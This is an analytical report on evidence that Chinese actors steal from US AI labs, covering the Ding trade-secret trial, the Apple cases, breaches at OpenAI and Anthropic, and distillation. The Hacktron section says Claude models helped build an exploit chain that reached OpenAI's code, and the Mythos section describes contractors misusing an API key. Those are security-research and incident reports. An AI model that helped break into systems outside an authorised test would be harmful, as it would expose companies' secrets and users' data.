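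Some evidence favoured DeepMind. The company had told House lawmakers in 2023 that it was rethinking how it published research because of what China might do with it. A source close to that meeting thought DeepMind's researchers paid more attention to security than academics did, though that is a low standard for a company with valuable secrets.

### The official who saw no Chinese copy

Edouard Harris also relayed a conversation between an AI worker and a security official at one lab. The official wasn't concerned about Chinese theft because the lab had seen no model in China that resembled its own work. Jeremie Harris paraphrased the reasoning as saying that nobody could have stolen anything, because no Chinese system had matched the lab's results on public leaderboards.

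A model could be stolen without a recognisable copy ever appearing. An intelligence agency would have good reason to hide the theft, because a recognisable copy would alert the lab and might lead it to close the route the spies had used. The agency could secretly use the model for hacking or research. A Chinese company that received only a stolen training method might use it in a model that looked nothing like the original, and a thief short of chips might take years to turn good methods into a competitive system.

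The absence of a recognisable copy is therefore only weak evidence against theft. If someone puts the chance of theft at 50 percent and thinks a thief would release such a copy one time in five, seeing none should lower their estimate to about 44 percent. The official treated the chance of theft as close to zero.

The official's reasoning would make the release of DeepSeek's R1 a sign of theft, but the release had other possible explanations. The weakness of the official's argument also does not prove Edouard Harris's conclusion that American work "is just being stolen on a routine basis".

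An insider told Edouard Harris about the conversation, and Harris told a reporter. The official never had a chance to explain the remark. If the account is right, someone whose job was to prevent theft had a serious misunderstanding, but the account can't show how common that misunderstanding was.

### "Almost certainly" penetrated

In April 2025 the Harrises published *America's Superintelligence Project*, based on a further year's work and more than 100 interviews. They spoke to lab researchers and executives, former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and people who had run hacking operations for governments. Arnold, who relied on it to argue for military-grade rules, credited the brothers with "extraordinary inside access", which he thought probably came from their relationship with the federal government. The State Department had made clear that the conclusions of their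 earlier work were not official, and the brothers' access doesn't make the new ones official either.

Their central judgement is that all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". Most of the report describes weaknesses that would make this possible, and long passages are blacked out. The most direct testimony comes from the first inquiry, when lab insiders told the brothers that states were regularly stealing leading model weights. The brothers don't explain how the insiders knew. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was "probably" spying on all of its work. The joke is good evidence of what staff believed, but the word "probably" suggests they hadn't seen proof of the spying.

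The Harrises write that later events justified these concerns. They cite Chinese hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer who took trade secrets, and hackers who obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft. All three cases show that American technology companies are targets, and two involved successful theft, but none involved the weights of a frontier model.

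Insiders told the brothers that executives at some top labs had shut down calls for stronger security from their own researchers, which fits Aschenbrenner's account of OpenAI. One former OpenAI researcher thought the company's leaders knew that China had probably penetrated it but didn't care, because the government would never seriously punish them for bad security, whereas they would lose power and glory if they fell behind in the race to AGI. Concern for relations with China wasn't part of his explanation, which he stressed was "just my guess" and not based on direct knowledge of their thinking.

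In November 2024, the Harris brothers toured a working AI data centre with former special forces operators. One operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the data centre's security lead said repairs would take at least six months. According to the brothers, the facility had cost about $2 billion. This is stronger evidence than a joke, because it comes from people with relevant experience who examined a real building and from the man responsible for its security. But the same operator thought cheap additions to the building could block the simplest versions of the attack. The attack was also sabotage, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to copy files from the data centre.

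The Harrises have a professional interest in the subject. Their firm advises the government, and their report offers officials further recommendations on request. Unlike hawks who dismiss runaway AI, they list loss of control among the main problems a national project would have to solve, and criticise the labs for cutting corners on it. They also acknowledge that most frontier labs improved their security somewhat after the first inquiry, so the older stories may not describe current practice.

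Andreessen went further than "almost certainly" and called the American labs "fully penetrated", but he described this as an assumption. He added no witness or incident to what the Harrises reported.

### Suspicion of foreign staff

The testimony about the labs' own employees is the hardest to act on. The Harrises call insider threats a big problem and write that a large fraction of researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals. They add that the CCP uses people with family, financial or other ties to mainland China, including US citizens, as intelligence sources. The Chinese state may well put pressure on such people, but this description also covers many Americans whose only tie to China is a grandparent.

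Screening staff by background would mostly catch innocent people. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* assumed that spies had compromised five of the 1,000 people with access to a leading lab's secrets. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 have family in China, and all five compromised employees are among them. The other 295, more than 98 percent of the group, would have done nothing wrong. Screening would also miss any compromised employee without Chinese relatives. Rules that apply to everyone, such as limiting who can access the weights and recording what they do, avoid both problems.

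The Honolulu Star-Advertiser story also notes that federal and California law forbid OpenAI to turn people away because of their nationality, and that policy researchers think a ban on foreign talent could significantly slow American AI. By some measures, China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said that the company needed "the best and brightest minds", that this "comes with some risks", and that it had to work out how to handle them.

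Staff nationality came up again in 2026, when Anthropic sued the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let it use the model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. The passages the court quotes discuss Anthropic's contract terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and the possibility that it would disable or alter its model during a military operation, but do not mention the nationality of its staff.

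The technology site AIChief reported that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, had disputed a government contention that employing foreign nationals made the company a security risk. He said in a court declaration that its personnel go through the government's own security clearance vetting. Officials probably raised the point in the lawsuit, since he answered it, but that is weak evidence that it drove their decision. The department's counterintelligence agency had earlier given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. The clearance allowed the company to support classified projects, but it was not a finding that no spy could steal its weights.

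In August 2026 the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law, and in October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government said it feared that Anthropic itself might sabotage military systems, so critics who cite the case as proof that Anthropic is open to Chinese espionage are confusing two different dangers.

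### What anonymous witnesses can know

Investigators had good reasons to promise anonymity. A former researcher told the Harrises that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Few employees will describe their company's failings under their own names if doing so might end their careers. Anonymous interviews can reveal careless habits and ignored warnings that no company would publish, and they are more convincing when people from different labs independently describe the same thing.

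Theft is harder to witness than careless security. A researcher can see a colleague take a laptop to a café, but would not normally see a foreign agency copying files. To know about that, the researcher would need to work on the lab's security team or hear from someone who did. When an investigator hides a source's job to protect them, readers can't tell whether the source was in a position to know about a theft.

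Interviews also can't show how widespread a problem is unless the investigator chooses people in a representative way. The Harrises worked through a network of contacts, and worried employees have more reason to talk than contented ones. If 20 of a lab's 1,000 employees think its security is terrible and only those 20 speak to an investigator, the investigator will hear the same opinion in every interview, even though only 2 percent of the staff hold it. When the report doesn't name the lab, the other employees have no chance to disagree.

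Anonymous testimony can still lead to on-the-record confirmation if it includes details a reporter can check. Two unnamed people told the New York Times roughly when the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI happened, which system the hacker had entered and when executives had told the staff. The newspaper could ask the company about those details, and a named spokesperson then acknowledged the incident. The insiders' claim that states regularly steal model weights included no lab, date or model that a reporter could ask about.

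## Court cases over stolen AI trade secrets

Court records can supply some of the detail and scrutiny that anonymous interviews lack, because prosecutors have to name a defendant, list what he took and persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt, while defence lawyers challenge each step. The fullest record of a theft from an AI developer concerns Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose conviction Mahmood cited to Congress. A jury convicted Ding on 14 counts in January 2026. That August, the trial judge threw out seven of the convictions, including every one that involved the Chinese government, a ruling that many accounts omit.

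### How the two crimes differ

A person who steals a company's secrets can commit one or both of two federal crimes. Trade-secret theft, under section 1832 of the criminal code, means taking a secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. Economic espionage, under section 1831, means taking it while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Both sections cover the same acts, including taking, copying, sending and possessing a secret, and differ mainly in the state of mind that prosecutors must prove.

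In a theft case, prosecutors must prove that the thief intended someone other than the owner to profit and knew that the owner would be harmed. In an espionage case, they need not prove either, but they must connect the theft to a foreign state. According to Reuters, the maximum penalty for each count is 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine for theft, and 15 years and $5 million for espionage.

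A thief can be guilty of economic espionage under section 1831 without ever speaking to a foreign official, provided he knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Before his trial, Ding asked for a dismissal, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria, of the federal court in San Francisco, refused because the statute does not require this, PYMNTS reported.

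The beneficiary of economic espionage can be a company as well as a ministry or an army. The law firm Sidley, in *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, quotes the statute's definition of a foreign instrumentality, which covers any entity "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government". A state-owned chipmaker would qualify, but a private start-up in Shanghai would qualify only if the state controlled or sponsored it. Whether stealing a file for a Chinese company counts as economic espionage can therefore depend on the company's ties to the state.

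For either crime, the information must be a real trade secret, meaning that it is valuable because it is secret and that its owner took reasonable steps to protect it. Prosecutors therefore have a reason to describe the victim's security favorably, so an indictment is a poor source on how good that security was.

### What Ding copied

According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. His job was to make graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI developers use, run efficiently, and it gave him authorised access to confidential designs. On May 21, 2022, he began copying the designs to a personal account on Google's cloud service.

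Google monitored some transfers out of its network, so Ding disguised his, using only basic computer skills. He copied the contents of Google's files into the Notes app on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them.

He continued transferring documents until May 2, 2023. By the government's count he took 1,255, with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. At trial, prosecutors focused on 105 of them, which they said contained trade secrets. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, gives the better-known figure of more than 2,000 pages, which probably covers only those 105 documents.

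Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories. Three concerned the Tensor Processing Unit, an AI chip Google designs for itself: the chip's internal specifications, the machines built around it and the software that manages them. Two covered Google's GPU machines and their software, and two covered a custom network card that moves data quickly between computers. A reader of the documents could learn a good deal about how Google makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Google trains its Gemini models on such machines, but none of the categories included a model's weights or training methods.

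The two sides disagreed about the documents' value. Law360's record of the case, *USA v. Ding*, lists a foreign-policy expert and a computer scientist from MIT among the government's witnesses on the documents' value to China and to Google's rivals. A technical expert for the defence told the jury that nobody could replicate Google's technology from the documents and that competitors would gain little from them. Ding's lawyers also denied that the documents were trade secrets. One lawyer accused Google and the prosecutors in her opening statement of trying to turn workplace rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

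The jury agreed with the government that these were trade secrets. It didn't have to decide how much they would have helped a Chinese company.

### Two start-ups and a talent plan

About three weeks after the first upload, Ding began receiving emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that aimed to speed up machine learning on GPUs. The emails indicated that Rongshu had offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. In October 2022, while still employed by Google, he flew to China and stayed for almost five months. From December he attended meetings to raise money for Rongshu, and the following April its chief executive told potential investors that Ding was its chief technology officer.

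By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software that distributes work across thousands of AI chips. Ding had worked with Google's version of this software, which prosecutors called the "brain" of Google's data centres. MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that trains and funds new companies, accepted Zhisuan and agreed to invest in return for a 7 percent stake.

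That November he pitched Zhisuan to investors at the programme's Demo Day in Beijing. The Wire China (2026), which sent a reporter to the trial, describes the pitch as his attempt to become a successful entrepreneur. Five days later he sent colleagues a document about Google's platform of ten thousand chips. "We just need to replicate and upgrade it," the document said, and then adapt the design to China's conditions. He did not tell Google about either company.

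The government's evidence about the Chinese state dates from the same few months. On November 17, Ding circulated a presentation that cited a 2017 plan by the State Council, China's cabinet, and newer rules encouraging domestic AI chips and software. In December he prepared an application to a state-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, similar to the Thousand Talents Program. He wrote that his product would help China have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". A company memo dated December 14 described plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

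After the verdict, the Justice Department said the trial evidence showed that he meant to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and develop custom chips with them.

Some of this is ordinary salesmanship, since founders in many countries quote government policy to investors to suggest that customers and subsidies will follow. The talent-plan application is stronger evidence, because in it Ding promised a national benefit to a programme run for that purpose. But all of it is consistent with a man who wanted his company to succeed and would take money from any source, including the state.

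### How Google found out

Google had far more security than the story of lab staff working in cafés suggests. It had guards, cameras and badge readers, required two-factor login, and limited the most sensitive documents to staff who needed them for their work. It logged file transfers and restricted network access for employees travelling in China. An alarm also alerted the security team if someone's account was active in one place while their badge opened a door in another.

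Ding had access to the documents through his job, and he used the Notes app to hide what he was copying. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days so that Ding would appear to be at work. The colleague later told Google that Ding had asked for this.

Google first noticed Ding's uploading on or about December 2, when he uploaded more files from China to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. On December 8 he signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any confidential material. The investigators did not yet know about the thousand or more files he had uploaded earlier, or about his two Chinese companies.

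Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7, and on December 26 he emailed his resignation. He downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which was after he had signed the statement.

Around December 29, Google learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, finding the earlier uploads. Camera footage revealed the trick with the badge. The FBI searched his home on January 6, the day before his flight.

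Google took more than 19 months to discover the first upload. It had recorded the evidence but had not recognised it, and searched the history only after learning about a public sales pitch. If Ding had kept quiet about his start-up and stopped uploading in May 2023, the thefts might have remained unnoticed.

The case is good evidence that one of the best-resourced AI developers could not reliably stop a single dishonest engineer from taking its design documents in 2022 and 2023. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop this kind of attacker, but RAND's scale covers the protection of model weights. A company may guard weights more closely than design documents, on systems that an engineer cannot copy from with a notes app.

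### The verdict and the missing link

The first indictment, in March 2024, charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft and none of economic espionage. When the Justice Department announced the arrest, Ismail Ramsey, then the US Attorney, said Ding was "secretly working to enrich himself and two companies" in China. A new indictment in February 2025 charged him with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secrets.

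The trial lasted 11 days. In his closing argument, Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, and that the government was asking jurors to speculate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts.

Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI counterintelligence official, called Ding's conviction the first on AI-related economic espionage charges and said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a brief by a Washington think tank, repeated both points a few days later. The claim that Ding acted on the government's behalf went further than the charges, which required prosecutors to prove that he knew or intended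 that the government would benefit.

Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. On June 29, Chhabria upheld the seven theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan" when he uploaded the files, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Chhabria left the espionage counts for a later decision.

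The difficulty with those counts was timing, because a defendant must have criminal intent when he commits the act. The indictment dated every count between June 2022 and April 17, 2023, but the evidence about the Chinese state came from the following autumn. At a June 2026 hearing, Chhabria told prosecutors it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April "based on what he did in September or October", according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

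Prosecutor Casey Boome argued that the jury's inference should stand because a reasonable juror could find that Ding had planned as early as May 2022 to make his own company succeed by partnering with Chinese state bodies. At an earlier hearing, Boome said it would be "remarkable" to rule that no rational juror could think Ding already had in mind what he did a few months later. Juries do infer earlier intentions from later acts, since people seldom write down a plan before carrying it out.

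But the dates also fit a simpler story. Ding may have taken the documents to improve his prospects, accepted a role at Rongshu, then started a company and sought customers and grants, some from the state. The government had no document from the months of the uploads that ruled this out to the judge's satisfaction. Chhabria called the inference "too great a leap".

Prosecutors also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. By then he had written the talent-plan application, or was about to, so his interest in the state was much easier to prove. One prosecutor called the uploads and the download separate instances of the same crime, while another called them parts of a single continuing scheme. Chhabria doubted that Ding could steal the same secrets again by moving them "to a different medium". He also said the government had never presented the download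 to the jury as a theft.

Fondo told the judge that prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences" at trial. The law also forbids possessing a stolen secret with the required intent, and Ding still had the secrets in December, but the indictment's dates ended in April. The government therefore lost partly because of how it framed the case. The evidence from autumn 2023 is still relevant to whether Ding hoped to help the Chinese state by the end of that year.

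In August, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) concluded from the ruling that a defendant's ineptitude and the timing of his acts can undermine proof that he meant to help a foreign government.

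Chhabria acquitted Ding of espionage because he decided that no reasonable jury could have been sure, on the evidence it heard, that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit China's government. He did not find that Ding had no such intention. Press accounts have sometimes blurred this reasoning. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributed the acquittal to prosecutors' failure to prove that Ding was working for China. They never had to prove that, and their failure was more serious because what they did have to prove was easier.

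### The sentence and the appeals

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000.

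The restitution equals about 13 months of the salary that Rongshu had offered. Ding's prison term is also short compared with that of Chenguang Gong, an engineer who pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft for transferring more than 3,600 files from a company in the Los Angeles area. Some of the files described technology for detecting missile launches. The Justice Department announced that Gong would serve 46 months, nearly four times as long as Ding. Stealing military technology is more serious, but a sentence like Ding's might do little to deter a thief who expects to gain a valuable company.

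The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage convictions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), an Associated Press report from October. Ding is appealing his own conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. If an appeals court disagrees with Chhabria, it could reinstate the espionage convictions without another trial, because a jury has already found Ding guilty.

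The Trump administration has also acted outside the courts. On October 19, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of American trade secrets. Officials can impose sanctions without convincing a jury, and this accusation doesn't depend on any benefit to the Chinese state. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Neither government's statement establishes whether Zhisuan ever used Google's documents.

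### Apple's car project and other cases

Three prosecutions over Apple's abandoned self-driving car project show a similar pattern, though Apple is not a frontier lab. Prosecutors charged all three men with trade-secret theft but not economic espionage.

Xiaolang Zhang told Apple in 2018 that he was leaving for Xiaopeng Motors, a Chinese carmaker. Apple's investigators found that he had downloaded confidential files and removed circuit boards and a server from a laboratory. FBI agents arrested him at San Jose airport that July, on his way to China. He pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing a document with schematics for a circuit board, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison.

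Prosecutors charged Jizhong Chen in January 2019, after a colleague reported seeing him take photographs in the project's workspace. Investigators found more than 2,000 files on his personal hard drive. He had also applied for a job at a Chinese self-driving company. Weibao Wang accepted a job at the American subsidiary of a Chinese company more than four months before he told Apple he was leaving. Agents searched his home in June 2018, and he flew to Guangzhou that night. In May 2023 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing Wang of stealing or trying to steal source code.

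A case from October 2026 comes closer to the algorithmic secrets that worry Aschenbrenner, which can leak through recorded conversations. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that prosecutors charged a former engineer on OpenAI's product team with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology. He had allegedly put the device inside toilet paper and hidden it behind a television.

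The reported allegations do not mention China. Prosecutors told the court that the engineer had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", and a judge ordered him to remain in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. Prosecutors raised those ties as a reason to detain him, which is not the same as accusing him of spying for Saudi Arabia, and no jury has yet ruled on the charge.

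| Defendant | What prosecutors say he took or sought | Connection to China | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Designs for AI chips, data centres and networking | Role at Rongshu; founded Zhisuan | Guilty of theft, just under a year in prison; acquitted of espionage by the judge; both sides appealing |
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | Circuit-board schematics | Planned job at Xiaopeng Motors | Pleaded guilty; 120 days in prison |
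| Jizhong Chen, Apple | Manuals, schematics and photographs | Applied to a Chinese self-driving company | Case still open in May 2023 |
| Weibao Wang, Apple | Source code for self-driving cars | Job at a Chinese company's US subsidiary | Left for China before he was charged |
| Former engineer, OpenAI | Recordings of executives' discussions | None in the reported allegations | In custody in October 2026 |

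None of these cases has produced the kind of evidence of state involvement that prosecutors had against Walter Liew, a California engineer who sold DuPont's method for making a white pigment. According to the indictment, Chinese officials had made the technology a priority, and Liew signed contracts worth about $28 million with companies in the state-owned Pangang Group. A jury convicted him in 2014, and he was sentenced to 15 years in prison. The case against Ding included no contracts with a state company made during the thefts.

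Even evidence like that doesn't guarantee that a case against the buyer will succeed. Prosecutors charged the Pangang companies in 2012, then spent years arguing over whether they could serve the summonses and whether the companies had immunity as arms of a foreign state. The trial began in July 2026. A week later, the government permanently dropped the case without explanation.

### What kind of theft reaches a court

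All five defendants worked for the companies they allegedly stole from. In the four cases with a Chinese connection, the evidence best fits a desire for a better job or a new business, and the material was mainly designs, manuals and code. The cases support the RAND experts' worry about insiders. They give less support to a general claim that companies take years to notice a theft. Google was slow, but Apple's investigators looked into Zhang soon after he resigned, and a colleague reported Chen.

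No prosecutor in these cases accused anyone of stealing a frontier model's weights. The Google and OpenAI cases involve companies that train frontier models, but neither defendant's reported job was in AI safety. Ding found his Chinese partners through a job offer and a start-up programme, and the charges against him don't involve a safety dialogue. His case is evidence that Google's protection against insiders was weak, but it doesn't show that AI safety advocates or their meetings with Chinese scientists were to blame.

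The cases can't rule out such thefts, because a theft reaches court only if the company notices it, tells the authorities and can identify a culprit. Prosecutors then need evidence they are willing to show in public and a defendant they can bring before a judge. Wang left for China before anyone charged him, and an intelligence officer who breaks into a network from China never has to enter the United States.

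The lawyer David Ryan said that economic espionage prosecutions are "heavily vetted" at every stage, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ's Midtrial Dismissal of Economic Espionage* (2026). That vetting should screen out weak accusations, but it also screens out cases of real theft that nobody can prove. Intelligence agencies may prefer losing a case to revealing how they learned of a theft.

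These filters could produce a very misleading sample. Suppose that insiders with business plans commit 50 thefts and foreign intelligence services commit another 50. If companies notice half of the insiders' thefts and prosecutors bring charges in 40 percent of those, there are ten cases. If companies notice a tenth of the intelligence services' thefts and prosecutors bring charges in 5 percent of those, the expected number of cases is 0.25. The public would see almost no spies in court, even though both groups stole equally often. These numbers are invented, but a bias in this direction is plausible because a professional spy is better trained to avoid arrest than Ding appeared to be.

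Prosecutors' choices may also make China's share of the thefts look larger than it is. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department ran a China Initiative, which gave priority to Chinese economic espionage, and investigators find more of the crimes they are told to look for. In April 2025, Chhabria indicated that he would probably let the espionage charges in the Ding case go to trial, but said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360. He still found the evidence strong enough to uphold the theft convictions. But an engineer who took the same files to a start-up in Toronto might have faced only a civil lawsuit, which would not appear in a count of criminal cases.

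## Break-ins, leaks and copying through public access

Many break-ins never lead to a trial, so the public learns of them only if a reporter finds a source, the intruder goes public or the company discloses them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had such incidents since 2023, but nobody has publicly tied the ones described here to China. In the best-documented cases of Chinese copying, companies put millions of questions to American models and trained their own models on the answers, which required no break-in.

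### A hacker in OpenAI's staff forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The hacker took algorithmic secrets, or at least staff conversations about them, but no model weights, because the intrusion did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The New York Times learned of the intrusion from two people familiar with it, and its report also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

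OpenAI's executives told employees about the intrusion at a company meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They saw no need to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not treat it as a national security matter because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign state.

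The executives may have been right about the hacker, but the newspaper didn't report why they believed this, and a competent spy would also try to look like a private individual. The FBI could have compared the intrusion with foreign operations it already knew about, but OpenAI didn't tell the bureau. The incident is therefore weak evidence for or against Chinese espionage. It does show that a frontier lab could keep the theft of technical secrets from the public for more than a year, until two insiders disclosed it.

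### Hacktron's three days

On July 25, 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm, took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and used them to reach the company's internal code. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that the three were in India. The researchers, Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini (2026), wrote in *Hacking OpenAI* that they had combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with another in its login system. Because employees can connect their accounts to other services, the researchers thought they could also have reached Slack messages and emails.

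The researchers proved their access by submitting a harmless change to OpenAI's main code repository, without reading anything sensitive, and then stopped. OpenAI learned of the problem from their report and fixed it in about 14 hours. In September it paid them $6,500. It said the reward was for the flaw on its own side, not for their actions against the forum, which another company hosted and OpenAI had excluded from its reward programme. The Hacker News (2026) stressed that this was security research and not a real-world attack, and nobody has suggested a Chinese role.

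*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal sources who said the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". Deutscher dates the entry to June, but the researchers' hour-by-hour timeline puts it in July. The researchers chose not to look around, so they can't say how much a thief could have learned.

The team needed less than 72 hours to get from its first discovery to the code. Three people working for three days put in nine days of work, well under the several weeks that RAND allows the lone professional an SL2 system should stop. But the team had begun studying frontier AI companies a few months earlier, so the three days exclude some of the preparation. Hacktron also reached code but not weights, which OpenAI may guard more closely.

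The attackers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a kind of help that RAND's 2024 scale did not anticipate, to develop a first version of the attack, which failed against OpenAI's forum. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and Deutscher reports that it quickly found a way past the remaining defence. If each new model reduces the effort that skilled hacking takes, a lab whose defences stay the same becomes easier to steal from. A fix for the forum software had also been available for about a year but not installed, so a foreign intelligence service might have found the same opening earlier and would have had no reason to report it.

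In May 2026, attackers got into two OpenAI employees' devices by tampering with software packages that many developers install. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*, they reached some internal code repositories and stole a few credentials. It was the second time in three months that outsiders had reached OpenAI's code. OpenAI said its investigators had found no evidence that the attackers compromised its core intellectual property.

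### Contractors with a key to Mythos

Anthropic's best-known incident involved people it had given access. In April 2026, the company learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. The contractors used it to run models unrelated to their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

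Anthropic described the episode that August in its Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the main facts. The route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been accessible for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no weights or customer data and did not get into the company's core networks.

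In April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, drew on Bloomberg's reporting about a private Discord group that had used Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training company, to guess where to find the model. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said that the group hadn't used the model for hacking.

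The two accounts probably describe the same incident, because the model, the month and the period of about two weeks match. They differ on how the users got in. Bloomberg said they used a contractor's own credentials, while Anthropic said they used a key that contractors had obtained through a flaw.

Neither account mentions Chinese involvement. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that if "some random Discord online forum" could reach Mythos, then "it's already been breached by China". A Chinese intelligence service could probably have done what the Discord group did, but Lindner offered no evidence that one had.

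There is better evidence of how easy an attempt would have been. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to Anthropic's models through its platforms for collecting human feedback. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted a threat actor could probably have got hired at one of those vendors before April 2026. Such a job might have been enough for a spy who wanted only to use Anthropic's models.

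Access through a key is much less damaging than a copy of the weights, because the company can cancel the key. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of what its answers could help people do, so even two weeks of unauthorised use defeated much of the restriction's purpose.

### Leaks without an intruder

Anthropic has also exposed secrets by mistake. Fortune learned of Mythos because Anthropic had left details about it in a publicly accessible database. *Anthropic Races to Contain Leak of Code Behind Claude AI Agent* (Schechner, April 1, 2026) reported that the company had accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool. Anthropic used a copyright request to get more than 8,000 copies and adaptations of the code removed.

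The code showed how Anthropic directs its model to do programming work but did not include the model itself. A Chinese competitor could have downloaded the code as easily as anyone else, without recruiting a spy. A copyright request can make a website delete a file, but it can't remove a copy that a rival has already saved.

These mistakes count against the idea that a lab with a strong interest in AI safety will also be careful with its secrets, but they are weak evidence that concern about safety caused the carelessness. Exposed databases and badly supervised contractors are common at companies that have never considered AI safety, and OpenAI and Google have had comparable lapses.

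### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that since at least late 2024 the six had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

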